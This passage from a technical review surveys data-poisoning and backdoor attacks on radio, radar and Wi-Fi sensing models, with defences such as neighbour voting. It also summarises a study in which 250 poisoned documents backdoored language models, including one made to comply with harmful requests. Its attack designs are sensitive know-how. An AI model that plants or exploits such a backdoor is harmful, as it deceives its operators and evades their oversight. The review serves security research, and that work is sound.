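For example, a batch might contain two pushes and a pull, with θ = 0.1, where the first push has a similarity of 0.8 to the second push and 0.2 to the pull. With correct labels, the first push's loss is about 0.002, so training on it changes the embeddings very little. If someone relabels the pull as "push", the loss rises to 3.0, and training reduces it by moving the pull's embedding towards those of the pushes.

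The share of wrong positive pairs is also larger than the share of false labels. If a random attack falsifies 20% of the labels, each of the five wrong labels receives 4% of a gesture's recordings. The chance that two recordings with the same label show the same gesture is then 0.8² + 5 × 0.04², or 65%, so 35% of the positive pairs are wrong. With 40% false labels, 61% are wrong.

### How far accuracy fell

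With correct labels, ordinary training reached 96.43% accuracy and contrastive learning 97.92%, a difference of about 34 of the 2,250 test recordings. When a random attack falsified 20% of the labels, both fell to around 70%. As the share of false labels grew, the contrastive system lost accuracy faster, which is consistent with its training on pairs, since one false label can affect every pair that includes that recording. With 40% of the labels falsified, its embeddings of the six gestures were almost completely mixed.

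The user's position can lower performance as much as falsified labels do. When ten people sat or stood 45 or 60 degrees to the side, angles absent from the training data, the contrastive system trained without falsified labels scored 67.75% and the ordinary one 59.83%.

Random flips harmed the contrastive system most, followed by inner-trajectory and then across-trajectory flips. Symmetric across-trajectory attacks did more damage than asymmetric ones, which Singha and colleagues attribute to the symmetric form involving more gestures. The symmetric attacks made both systems nearly unusable once more than 30% of the labels were false.

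The same explanation may account for part of the overall ranking. A random attack affects all six gestures, while the other attacks affect "a few". If an attack made the system misclassify every push and pull but didn't affect the other four gestures, accuracy would still be about 67%. An attacker who only wants the system to confuse push with pull may therefore prefer the inner-trajectory attack, even though it lowers average accuracy less than random flipping.

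### A defence in which neighbours vote

Singha and colleagues' defence needs no recordings with trusted labels. It adapts a method for images from *Selective-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022).

Training starts with unsupervised contrastive learning, which uses no labels, so false labels cannot affect this stage. The method treats two versions of the same sample as a positive pair and all other samples as different. Similar recordings tend to end up with similar embeddings.

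The defence then finds the 250 nearest neighbours of each recording and uses their most common label as the recording's pseudo-label. If a recording labelled "pull" has 200 neighbours labelled "push", its pseudo-label is "push".

The defence then does a second count, of the neighbours' pseudo-labels, to decide which recordings to trust. If 240 of the 250 neighbours have the pseudo-label "push", the label "push" gets an estimated probability of 96% and a loss of −ln 0.96, or 0.04. A label that only 5 neighbours have gets a loss of 3.9. The defence keeps the recordings whose original labels have a low loss, called confident samples, and sets a separate threshold for each gesture so that no gesture dominates the selection.

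Any two confident samples with the same label form a confident pair. The similarities within these pairs provide a threshold for accepting further pairs from the rest of the data. Some of these extra pairs are useful even though both labels are false. Two pulls that the attacker has labelled "push" still form a correct pair, because the contrastive loss depends only on whether the two samples belong to the same class.

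The network then trains on the confident pairs and continues training without labels on the rest of the data. After each pass through the data, the defence repeats the selection with the improved embeddings. Finally, a new classifier trains on the confident samples.

With 20% false labels, the defended system was almost as accurate as without an attack. With 40% false labels, its accuracy stayed above 90% against all the attacks. Its accuracy also stayed above 90% when random flips falsified 80% of the labels, while both undefended systems were about as accurate as guessing.

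On clean data, the defended system reached 98.78%, which was 0.86 points above the contrastive system. Singha and colleagues attribute the gain to removing low-quality samples. But the defence also blends pairs of samples during training (mixup), which may explain the gain. In Li, Xia and colleagues' tests on clean images with 100 classes, an earlier method with mixup raised accuracy from 72.66% to 77.48%, and their own method added only 0.46 points.

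### Why 80% false labels can leave 90% accuracy

A random attack divides the false labels among five alternatives. When it falsifies 80% of the labels, the true label keeps 20% and each wrong label gets 16%. Among 250 neighbours that all show a push, "push" gets about 50 votes and each other label about 40. The vote can still identify pushes until the share of false labels, p, reaches 83%, where 1 − p = p/5.

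The margin of ten votes is small. If the flips are independent, chance variation gives a wrong label the most votes in over a third of cases, so a single count could not produce 90% accuracy. The second count helps because the correct pseudo-label wins around 60% of the time, while five alternatives share the rest. It helps less than it would with independent votes, because neighbouring recordings have many neighbours in common and so share some of their errors. Repeating the selection with better embeddings presumably accounts for the remaining improvement.

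Results on images are similar. With ten classes and 80% of labels replaced at random, Li, Xia and colleagues' method reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 26.1% for ordinary training. Because some of the random replacements were correct, 28% of each class's examples had the true label and 8% had each wrong label, a wider margin than in the radar test.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that ordinary networks could learn to recognize handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a related result for uniform noise, but only for networks whose estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Singha and colleagues' ordinary network had 6,300 recordings and failed when 80% of the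 labels were falsified. Ordinary training did not extract the information about the correct classes that remained in those labels.

### Attackers who choose their flips

Swapping labels between two classes defeats the vote much more efficiently. If the attacker swaps 40% of the labels between push and pull, a push sample has about 150 neighbours labelled "push" and 100 labelled "pull". At 50% the vote is tied, and above that the defence assigns the wrong label.

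| Attack on the labels | Votes for the true label | Votes for the strongest wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% false | 150 | 20 |
| Random, 80% false | 50 | 40 |
| Swap, 40% false | 150 | 100 |
| Swap, 50% false | 125 | 125 |
| Swap, 60% false | 100 | 150 |

These are expected votes when all 250 neighbours show the same gesture. They fit a surprising finding by Singha and colleagues, that random flips did the most harm to the undefended systems but the least to the defended one. With 40% of labels falsified, the correct gesture leads by 130 votes under random flips but by only 50 under a swap. The lead shrinks further when some neighbours show a different gesture. If 50 of a push's 250 neighbours were really pulls, the same swap would leave "push" ahead by only 140 votes to 110.

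The defended system stayed above 90% accuracy in the 40% tests, so no attack can have made it misclassify every example of a gesture. With six equally common gestures, a system that called every push a pull could be at most 83% accurate. Two gestures make up only a third of the data, so an attacker could not falsify 40% of all labels within them. Either the false labels were spread over more gestures, or the percentages refer only to the gestures under attack.

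An attacker who targets only one or two gestures would need far fewer false labels. The training set has about 1,050 recordings of each gesture. To make "pull" the majority label for pushes, the attacker has to relabel just over 525 push recordings, or 8.3% of all training labels. Swapping push and pull in both directions takes twice as many, or 16.7%. The reported tolerance of 80% false labels is therefore weak evidence that the defence would resist this attacker.

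Even fewer false labels might be enough if the attacker controls recordings that resemble each other. An average volunteer contributed about 42 training recordings per gesture, too few to outvote 250 neighbours. But a contractor who recorded everything in one of the four training rooms would control about 260 pushes, or 4% of the training set. If the embeddings grouped recordings by room, those false labels would win the vote in that room. It is an open question whether the error would carry over to other rooms.

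Research outside RF sensing offers more systematic ways to choose which labels to flip. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe a method that searches for the most damaging labels by predicting how the model will train on them. The labels it chooses also work against models the attacker cannot inspect. Another method, FLIP, plants a backdoor by changing only the labels, whereas most backdoor attacks also change the training signal. Singha and colleagues' attacks follow fixed rules, so their results do not show how much an optimised attack could achieve.

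### Wearable sensors and trusted labels

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* used smartphone motion data from 30 people who walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The attack changed labels at random, as a dishonest contributor to a crowdsourced dataset might. With 15% false labels, accuracy fell from 94% to 39% for a neural network and from 92% to 56% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With 30% false labels, accuracy fell to 19% for the neural network and 27% for the random forest.

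These falls are surprisingly large. When 30% of labels are flipped at random, 70% of the samples in a class keep their true label and each of the five wrong labels gets only 6%, so a method that averages many trees should lose much less. The experiment used a single random set of flips for each setting, so a search for especially harmful flips can't explain the falls. The figures are weak evidence of what random flipping does in general.

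Unlike the radar defence, this one sets aside 5% to 25% of the training data as trusted, on the assumption that the operator collected these samples under supervision. Each incoming sample then receives the most common label among its nearest trusted neighbours (nine in the main test). When 30% of the labels were false, this restored the neural network to 89%.

This defence does not use the attacker's labels to decide which labels are correct, so it should work even if the attacker completely swaps two labels. It needs a supervised dataset that covers the movements and surroundings the system will encounter. The radar defence does not need such a dataset, but it relies on the true label usually being the most common one among similar recordings.

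In activity recognition with wearables, *Hyperbolic DivideMix* (2026), a method for learning from noisy labels, helped most with similar activities such as running and jumping.

### Labels that never leave the device

In federated training, each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends only the updated model to a server, which combines the copies. The server never receives the recordings or their labels, so it cannot check a recording's label against the labels of similar recordings.

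The closest radio experiment involved locating phones rather than tracking people's movements. Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha (2024), in *SAFELOC*, studied systems that infer a phone's position from the strengths of nearby Wi-Fi signals. Each phone labels its new measurements with the positions the current model predicts, then trains on them. A malicious phone replaces those positions with false ones. This label flipping increased the average error of two earlier systems to about 3.5 and 3.9 times normal.

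Their defence includes a detector for altered signals, but it cannot detect label flipping because the measurements are genuine. The server therefore compares each submitted model with the shared one and multiplies every weight by 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the size of the difference. A weight that differs by 0.25 keeps 80% of its value, and one that differs by 1 keeps half. Under label flipping, the average error was 1.2 to 2.11 times lower than in the competing systems, though it rose to 4.38 metres in the strongest test.

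Detecting label flipping by looking for unusual weights assumes that false labels produce them. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which studies federated training on images, warns that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size. Its method instead looks for participants whose reported accuracy is lower than their mix of labels would suggest. When 40% of participants flipped all their labels, the method identified every attacker without false alarms, but detection was limited when attackers falsified their reports and participants had very different mixes of labels.

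How much one participant's false labels affect the combined model depends on how the system combines the participants' models. In *BRFID* (2026), Muallem, Kausar and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels of one of three participants in a network intrusion detector. The accuracy of that participant's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the combined model remained stable. Their system pools decision trees instead of averaging weights, so the result may not apply to a neural network for RF sensing. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), flipping all the labels at the 70 most accurate nodes reduced average accuracy to 53%, about the level of guessing, although an attacker may not know which nodes those are.

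Researchers are already building shared training for Wi-Fi sensing. *FL-CsLoc-DH* (2026) has participants collect CSI in different areas to train a localisation system, and notes that incorrect pseudo-labels can reinforce their own errors. The system in *Federated learning framework for Wi-Fi-based cross-environment human action recognition* (2025) reaches 80.14% accuracy in a new environment from one sample per action. Swapping two of those labels would give both actions the wrong name, with no correctly labelled local recordings of either to offset the error. Recordings from elsewhere may not help much, since Yin and colleagues' Wi-Fi gesture models recognised fewer than one recording in ten from the other building.

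## Experiments with backdoors

Label flipping makes a model worse at recognising the affected gestures in general, and an operator may notice this in testing. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the attacker puts false labels only on recordings that contain the trigger.

*SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, calls this dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger but keeps the correct label, usually on samples that already belong to the target class. Someone checking the labels finds nothing wrong, but the network is also less likely to learn the trigger, because it can predict the label from the rest of the signal.

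### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a pattern that software adds to stored data. In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the raw samples that a receiver records. They attacked networks that identify a signal's modulation (how it encodes data) and networks that identify the transmitting device. The attack succeeded more than 99.2% of the time, and accuracy on clean signals fell by less than 0.6%. However, their attacker has a lot of control, because this person works for the company that trains the model and adjusts the network and the trigger together. The attacker also later needs malware on the victim's receiver to insert the trigger.

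A transmitter can also send the trigger as part of its signal. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a simulated attack that drives the transmitter's power amplifier beyond its linear range and uses the resulting distortion as the trigger. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) adds a pattern to chosen parts of the signal before transmission. In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025), the trigger is a particular condition of the channel, the path between transmitter and receiver. The receiver reconstructs an image of the attacker's choice under that condition and the correct image under most others.

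Finally, the trigger can be a physical object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven common objects as triggers for image classifiers. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that image backdoors become much less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from what it was in training. A radar trigger has the same problem, because a reflector's position in the heatmap changes whenever the person wearing it moves.

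Han and colleagues' 2025 survey covers a backdoor on radio localisation but none on activity or gesture recognition. Bi and colleagues have since filled that gap for radar, but it seems to remain open for Wi-Fi. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) describes a related attack on models that classify sensor readings, which adds a perturbation that changes over time. A router's altered preamble would be an obvious candidate for a Wi-Fi trigger, since it puts the same pattern into the CSI whatever the person is doing.

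### A backdoor in a simulated conference room

The backdoor in Han and colleagues' survey comes from Zhao, Wang and Mao's *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization* (2023). They attacked convolutional networks that estimate a device's coordinates from the signals at a base station with many antennas. Each input is a grid showing how much signal arrives from each angle at each delay, computed from the CSI with two Fourier transforms. The data came from a public simulation of a conference room and an outdoor area.

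The first trigger adds a fixed value to one corner cell of the grid. In the conference room, it raised the network's root mean square error from about 0.95 to about 20 metres. Poisoning one sample for every 200 clean ones was enough for all but the weakest triggers. A trigger equal to the smallest value in the clean grids failed at that rate and worked only with one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones.

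The 20-metre error mostly reflects where the attacker placed the target. The devices' true positions lie around coordinates (27, 9), and the attacker's target was (0, 0), about 28 metres away and outside the room. A network that always output (0, 0) would have an error of about 20 metres when averaged over the two coordinates. The trigger therefore worked almost perfectly, but an operator could reject these positions simply by checking that they are inside the building. A false position within the room would be harder to detect, and Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

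The clean error of 0.95 metres is also large, given that the positions cover an area of only 1.2 by 5.5 metres. If they are evenly spread, always answering with the middle of that area gives an error of about 1.15 metres.

The second trigger is a faint pattern of random noise over the whole grid, and it can be too faint for the backdoor to work. In the conference room, when the noise's average and spread were both a tenth of the smallest clean value, the error was 19.67 metres with and without the trigger. The network had learned the false position but could not distinguish inputs with the trigger from clean ones, so it gave wrong positions for both.

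Zhao and colleagues add both triggers after the signal processing and leave more realistic attacks to future work. A single altered cell would be hard to produce by radio, because a real reflection spills into neighbouring cells.

### A metal plate and a sequence of heatmaps

Bi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the attacker wear a real reflector, an aluminium plate about 5 or 10 centimetres across. The plate needs no power and no synchronisation with the radar. The attacker knows the design of the operator's network but has no access to the operator's computer.

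The backdoor is harder to plant in a sequence of 32 heatmaps than in a single image. A trigger in a frame that contributes little to the LSTM's summary may have hardly any effect, and the attacker also wants to change as few frames as possible. The best place for the plate differs from frame to frame because the hand and body move, but the plate has to stay in one place.

To choose the frames, Bi and colleagues train a surrogate model on clean data and apply SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. It measures how much the output changes when a frame joins a set of other frames, and averages this over the possible sets:

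φᵢ = Σ w(z) [f(z ∪ {i}) − f(z)].

φᵢ is the importance of frame i, z ranges over sets of the other frames, f is the model's output and w(z) is the weight of each set. Suppose a gesture had only two frames, A and B, and the score for "push" were 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.3 when B is absent and by 0.5 when B is present, so A's importance is the average, 0.4. Adding B raises it by 0.2 when A is absent and by 0.4 when A is present, so B's importance is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, which is the total rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

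SHAP accounts for interactions between frames, which a test that removes one frame at a time would miss. But it measures which frames matter most when a clean model recognises the gesture. Bi and colleagues assume that a backdoored model will also respond most strongly to a trigger in those frames.

They choose the plate's position with a simulator, because testing a real plate at every point on the body would be impractical. Software turns a video of the gesture into a moving three-dimensional mesh of the body, made of small triangles. The simulator computes a reflection for every triangle visible to the radar. The reflection's strength depends on the triangle's area, material and distance, and its phase depends on the path length. The sum of these reflections gives the radar signal, with or without a plate, and the usual Fourier transforms turn that signal into a heatmap.

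The surrogate's convolutional network then extracts features from both versions. The search favours positions where the plate changes these features a lot, which helps the LSTM to detect the trigger, but changes the heatmap only a little, which is meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary gestures. Finally, Bi and colleagues choose one position as close as possible to the best positions for all the frames, giving more weight to the important frames.

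### Attacking in a different room

For the clean data, three participants performed six hand movements in a dormitory hallway, at four distances and three angles. Each participant repeated each movement 40 times at each of the 12 positions, for a total of 8,640 samples. The clean model was 99.42% accurate, with ten errors on 1,728 test samples. The test was easy because those samples came from the same people, positions and hallway as the training data.

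The attack recordings were made in a classroom, where the attacker wore the plate and performed each attacked movement nine times at each position. Eight of these recordings were for testing, and the ninth supplied frames for poisoning. To make a poisoned sample, Bi and colleagues replaced the most important frames of a clean recording with frames that showed the plate, and gave the sample the target label. In the tests, the plate was present in all 32 frames.

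They trained the model 30 times for each setting and averaged the results. The table gives the results for an injection rate of 0.4, with 8 of the 32 frames replaced.

| Movement and target label | Target label returned | Any wrong label returned | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push as pull | Over 80% | About 90% | About 95% |
| Left swipe as right swipe | Over 80% | About 90% | About 90% |
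| Push as right swipe | Over 60% | About 85% | Over 90% |
| Push as anticlockwise turn | Over 70% | About 90% | Over 90% |

As with label flipping, the attack is more likely to produce the intended label when the two movements are similar. A push and a pull cover the same path, so the trigger has to change less of what the network has learned. For dissimilar pairs, many attacks still caused an error, but not the intended one.

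Bi and colleagues call the attack highly stealthy because accuracy on clean data stays high. But a fall from 99.4% to 90% multiplies the number of errors by about 17, whereas the road-sign backdoor in *BadNets* reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. If all the errors were on the attacked movement, one of six, the model would misclassify about a quarter of ordinary pushes in the first row and more than half of ordinary left swipes in the second. An operator who checked accuracy for each movement separately might notice this.

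Optimising the poisoned frames and the plate's position made a large difference. The attack succeeded 84% of the time with both optimised, 66% with the plate in a poor position, such as on the leg, 57% when the attacker poisoned the first eight frames instead of the most important ones, and 48% with neither optimised. But these alternatives are weak, because the hand may barely have started to move in the first eight frames, and the system's clutter removal could weaken the reflection from a plate on a leg that stays still. A comparison with randomly chosen frames and positions would better show how much the optimisation adds.

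Hiding the plate under clothing barely affected the attack, which still had a success rate of 82%. Millimetre waves pass through fabric, so the radar detects a trigger that people can't see.

The attack also worked at angles and distances absent from the training data. It succeeded every time at all seven angles from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, but failed occasionally at some distances. These results are not directly comparable with the 84% average because Bi and colleagues used their best-trained model for this test, and an attacker cannot choose which of 30 training runs the operator will deploy.

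### The plate or the room

The poisoned frames differ from the rest of the training data in showing the plate and in coming from the classroom. Since the attack tests also took place in the classroom, the network could have learned to respond partly to the room. The wireless image attack that uses the channel as its trigger shows that a network can learn such a cue.

Clutter removal should reduce this problem, because it suppresses reflections from furniture and walls. The drop from 84% to 66% when the plate was in a poor position also suggests that the plate helps activate the backdoor. If the room alone activated it, moving the plate should have made little difference.

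The two plate sizes gave nearly the same results, even though the larger plate has four times the area and the simulator's formula makes the strength of a reflection proportional to area. The smaller plate's reflection may already be strong enough for the network to detect, or the network may rely partly on something other than the plate.

Bi and colleagues report no gestures performed in the classroom without the plate. Such recordings would help to settle the question and would also show how many of the wrong labels are ordinary mistakes in an unfamiliar room. This matters most for the column that counts any wrong label, because a model trained in a single hallway would probably make some errors in a classroom even without the plate.

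### What an injection rate of 0.4 means

Bi and colleagues never define the injection rate, but their sample counts narrow down what it could mean. Their SHAP analysis used 6,912 samples, exactly the number left from the 8,640 after 1,728 were set aside for testing. If these 6,912 samples were the training set, it contained about 1,152 samples of each movement.

The poisoning rate of 0.4 is most likely a share of the attacked movement's samples, which makes about 461 poisoned pushes, or 6.7% of the training set. If it were a share of the whole training set, the attacker would need about 2,765 poisoned pushes, more than twice the number of clean ones. That would contradict the assumption that the attacker supplies only a small portion of the data.

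Even this is a lot, because the attacker would have to supply more pushes than any of the three participants, who each contributed about 384 to the training set. The attacker would need few recordings of the plate, though. One recording at each of the 12 positions provided the frames for all the poisoned samples, so each was used about 38 times on average. The attacker would still need hundreds of ordinary recordings to insert those frames into.

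### Compared with images and text

Researchers define the poisoning rate differently. Zhao and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean ones, while *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) divides by the total. The two definitions give similar figures at low rates. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* defines the rate as the share of symbols poisoned within a single training example, which is not comparable with either.

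Some image backdoors need far less poisoning than the plate did. *WPDA* (2026) reports 98.12% success on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after poisoning 2 of 50,000 training images. But low poisoning rates do not work for every method. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compared backdoor methods on contrastive learning, the kind of training that Singha and colleagues used for radar. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one method reached 97.9% success on one network design, while two others did no better than chance. The successful method almost completely failed on a more complex image set.

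Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a backdoor attack on a language model depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

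| Attack | Poisoned samples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, radar | About 461, on the likeliest reading | 6.7% | 84% success for the optimised attack |
| *WPDA*, images | 2 | 0.004% | 98.12% success |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 250 | 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |

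The radar attack needed less than twice as many poisoned samples as the attack on the largest language model, but they made up a share of the data about 40,000 times as large. Most of the difference in percentages therefore comes from the small size of radar datasets.

It is unknown whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data matters more in radio. Bi and colleagues varied the injection rate but kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the number and the share rose together. With ten times as much clean data, an attacker would need about 4,600 poisoned pushes instead of 461 if the share is what matters, but still only 461 if the number is. An experiment that held the number of poisoned samples constant while adding clean recordings could distinguish these cases.

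*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the language-model result involved a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex one in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning that makes a model comply with harmful requests. A backdoor that makes a model classify a push as a pull has to override a clear movement in the signal, which may take more examples than getting a model to add gibberish to the end of a text.

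### Defences tested and proposed

Tang and colleagues tested their digital attack against two well-known defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and it got past both. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would push all inputs to that label, and it flags the model if one label needs an unusually small pattern. STRIP mixes an incoming sample with several clean ones and checks whether the predicted label changes. An ordinary sample's label should change with the mixture, while a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label.

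Nobody has reported testing either defence against the metal plate. Both work best when a trigger produces the target label on any input. Bi and colleagues poisoned only one movement at a time, and the plate might not cause the other five to be classified as the target. In that case, Neural Cleanse would not find a small pattern that works on all inputs, and mixing a triggered push with other gestures might disable the backdoor and make the sample look normal.

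Bi and colleagues propose three defences but test none of them. One is a separate model that detects reflectors in the heatmaps, both in training data and during use. The same plate looks different at each position and orientation, so they suggest giving the detector the position and orientation too. False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Bi and colleagues note that a metal credit card could serve as a trigger. A detector sensitive enough to find one would also flag many harmless people with phones, keys or belt buckles.

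Another proposal is to add samples that contain triggers but have correct labels. If the training set includes many pushes with a plate and the label "push", the plate no longer predicts "pull". The operator would need enough of these samples to outweigh the poisoned ones, and would have to guess where an attacker might wear a plate. Bi and colleagues suggest producing the correctly labeled samples with generative models. Their simulator could also produce them. It takes about 75 seconds per gesture, so 1,000 samples would take about 21 hours on their computer.

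Their remaining proposal is to add a camera or a laser scanner, though they caution that these sensors are also vulnerable to physical backdoors. However, if a camera recognises a push while the radar reports a pull, the disagreement is enough to raise an alarm, even if the camera cannot see the plate. But adding a camera removes one of the main reasons for using radar, which is to keep cameras out of the room.

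Bi and colleagues make poisoned samples by replacing 8 of 32 frames with frames from another recording, which may make the hand or body jump between neighbouring heatmaps. An easier check would be to have a program look for such jumps before training. An attacker could avoid the jumps by wearing the plate throughout the recording, though this would change every frame.

Singha and colleagues' neighbour vote, designed for false labels, could also catch some poisoned samples. Three quarters of the frames in a poisoned push still show an ordinary push, so its nearest neighbours might mostly be ordinary pushes, and the vote would reject the label "pull". But if the plate makes the poisoned samples resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary pushes, the vote fails, because there are about 461 poisoned samples, enough to fill all 250 places among a sample's neighbours.

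An operator who cannot find the poisoned samples could continue training on recordings made under supervision. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. For a radar model, the operator could measure the effect by having someone wear a plate during the final tests.

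## Attacks on authentication of people and devices

Some authentication systems recognise people by how they disturb a signal. Others recognise transmitters by their radio fingerprints, which can come from small flaws in the transmitter's hardware or from the path its signal takes to the receiver.

### Two kinds of radio fingerprint

A hardware fingerprint comes from manufacturing tolerances. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, name three sources: an oscillator that runs slightly fast or slow, a mismatch between the signal's two components, and an amplifier that distorts the signal. An 868.1 MHz oscillator that runs one part in a million fast transmits 868 Hz too high. The receiver can still decode the data, but the error helps identify the device.

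On Wi-Fi, such flaws also show in the phases of the channel state information (CSI). Delays and clock errors tilt the phase in a straight line across the subcarriers, whereas hardware flaws bend it. *PhyFinAtt* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the line and keeps the bend. If the phases at the lowest, middle and highest subcarriers are 10, 24 and 30 degrees, a line between the outer two passes through 20 in the middle, so the deviation there is 4 degrees. In an empty room, ten measurements of the same device gave almost identical curves.

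A channel fingerprint authenticates a device by the radio channel between its location and the receiver's. *Fingerprints in the Ether* (2009) proposed this method and studied it in surroundings where nothing moved. The fingerprint identifies the device's location, not the device itself, so a genuine device may fail the check after somebody shifts it along a desk. At 5 GHz, moving a device 3 cm can change the length of a path by half a wavelength.

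A hardware fingerprint moves with the device, but Xie, Peng and Zhang (2024) point out in *Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset* that it reaches the receiver mixed with the effects of the channel. Ma and colleagues processed their signals to reduce those effects, and their networks stayed above 92% accuracy on recordings from different days. However, the transmitters and the receiver were stationary and two metres apart.

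### Locking someone out and passing as someone else

An attacker may want to lock out a genuine user or impersonate a particular one. Suppose a system has enrolled Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and the test contains the same number of recordings of each. The attacker wants the system to accept other people as Dan.

| What the attacked system answers | Wrong answers overall | Ana, Ben and Cleo accepted as Dan |
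|---|---|---|
| A name at random | 75% | 25% |
| Always "Ben" | 75% | 0% |
| Always "Dan" | 75% | 100% |
| Always "unknown" | 100% | 0% |

The first three attacks have the same untargeted success rate, but the second lets nobody pass as Dan and the third lets everyone do so. The last attack has the highest untargeted success rate but is useless for impersonation.

A system that can only output one of the four names will assign one to a stranger even without an attack, so if the door opens for everyone on the list, the stranger always gets in. To prevent this, the system must be able to output "unknown", usually by requiring a minimum similarity to an enrolled user. An attack that only scrambles the signal then tends to lock genuine users out. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine users.

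*CSI-RFF* (2026) describes a hardware-fingerprinting system of this kind for 15 ordinary Wi-Fi cards carried by a mobile robot. With strong signals, a clear line of sight and 20 CSI measurements per decision, it detected close to 99% of attackers and raised no false alarms. This rate measures how well the system distinguishes unfamiliar hardware, which is easier than detecting a deliberate forgery.

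### One perturbation for several sensing systems

*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* presents WiIntruder, an attack meant to disrupt many kinds of Wi-Fi sensing with one perturbation sent from a separate transmitter. The researchers designed it using three systems they could inspect, which recognise gestures, estimate breathing rate and identify people by everyday activities. They then attacked four others, which recognise 15 gestures, classify breathing, identify people by gait and locate them in a room.

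The perturbation transfers between systems only if it disturbs features they all depend on. While training the three known systems, the researchers record how much each internal feature contributes to the training loss. They take a large contribution as a sign that the feature reflects the person's behaviour rather than a peculiarity of one network, so they aim to change those features most.

The published formula does not match this aim, because it divides each feature's change by the feature's importance. A one-unit change would add only 0.25 to the score that the search maximises if the feature's importance is 4, but 1 if its importance is 1. The software may therefore differ from the formula. In the tests, the weighting did lower authentication accuracy by a further 32.5 percentage points.

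The search uses a particle swarm. Each candidate perturbation is a list of values, one per subcarrier. In every round, each candidate moves, with some randomness, towards both the best list it has reached and the best list any candidate has reached. The random phase shift that allows for poor timing is the same for all packets under one perturbation. The researchers then keep the candidate that works best despite changes in phase and strength.

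They also tested the attack without this allowance for poor timing, and give 39.5% as the reduction in authentication accuracy. Their wording leaves unclear whether this is the reduction that remained without the allowance or the amount that the allowance added. Either way, the full version reduced accuracy by 68.3 points, and at least 28.8 of those depended on the allowance.

WiIntruder avoids a fixed pattern by using a generative adversarial network to produce variants of the best candidate and switching between them every 0.2 seconds. The received CSI varied more than ten times as widely as when the original was used repeatedly, while accuracy under attack differed by at most 2.1 points. But when the researchers retrained the sensing systems to recognise perturbed CSI, detection exceeded 97%, so a defender who has samples of the attack can detect it despite the variation.

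### What WiIntruder did to authentication and breathing

In a meeting room and an office, the researchers sent the perturbation between real software-defined radios, with the attacker's single antenna at eight positions. Authentication accuracy fell by 68.3 percentage points to 22.5%. Gesture accuracy fell by 79.6 points to 9.2%, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 gestures. Results in the two rooms differed by less than one point.

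For respiration, which here means classifying states such as normal breathing and coughing rather than measuring breaths per minute, the fall was 65.2 points. The researchers are concerned about false alarms in health care, but a missed alarm could hide a patient's distress.

Localisation accuracy fell by 78.4 points even though the perturbation was designed without any localisation system, which is the best evidence that it transfers between applications. It is harder to tell how much of the loss of accuracy plain interference would have caused, because the accuracy tests include no random signal of equal strength and the perturbation can be as large as the largest variation in energy caused by the person's own movement.

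The authentication result is weak evidence about impersonation. The accuracy figure combines decisions on genuine and false samples, so it doesn't show how many genuine users the system rejected or how many strangers it accepted. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants, and 22.5% accuracy would be roughly the level of guessing with four enrolled people but more than twice that level with ten. The attack was untargeted, and the paper's example of harm is the rejection of a valid user. Li and colleagues' altered preamble, which had 83.83% targeted success, is much stronger evidence that an attack can steer a system towards a chosen person.

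### People who walk through the signal

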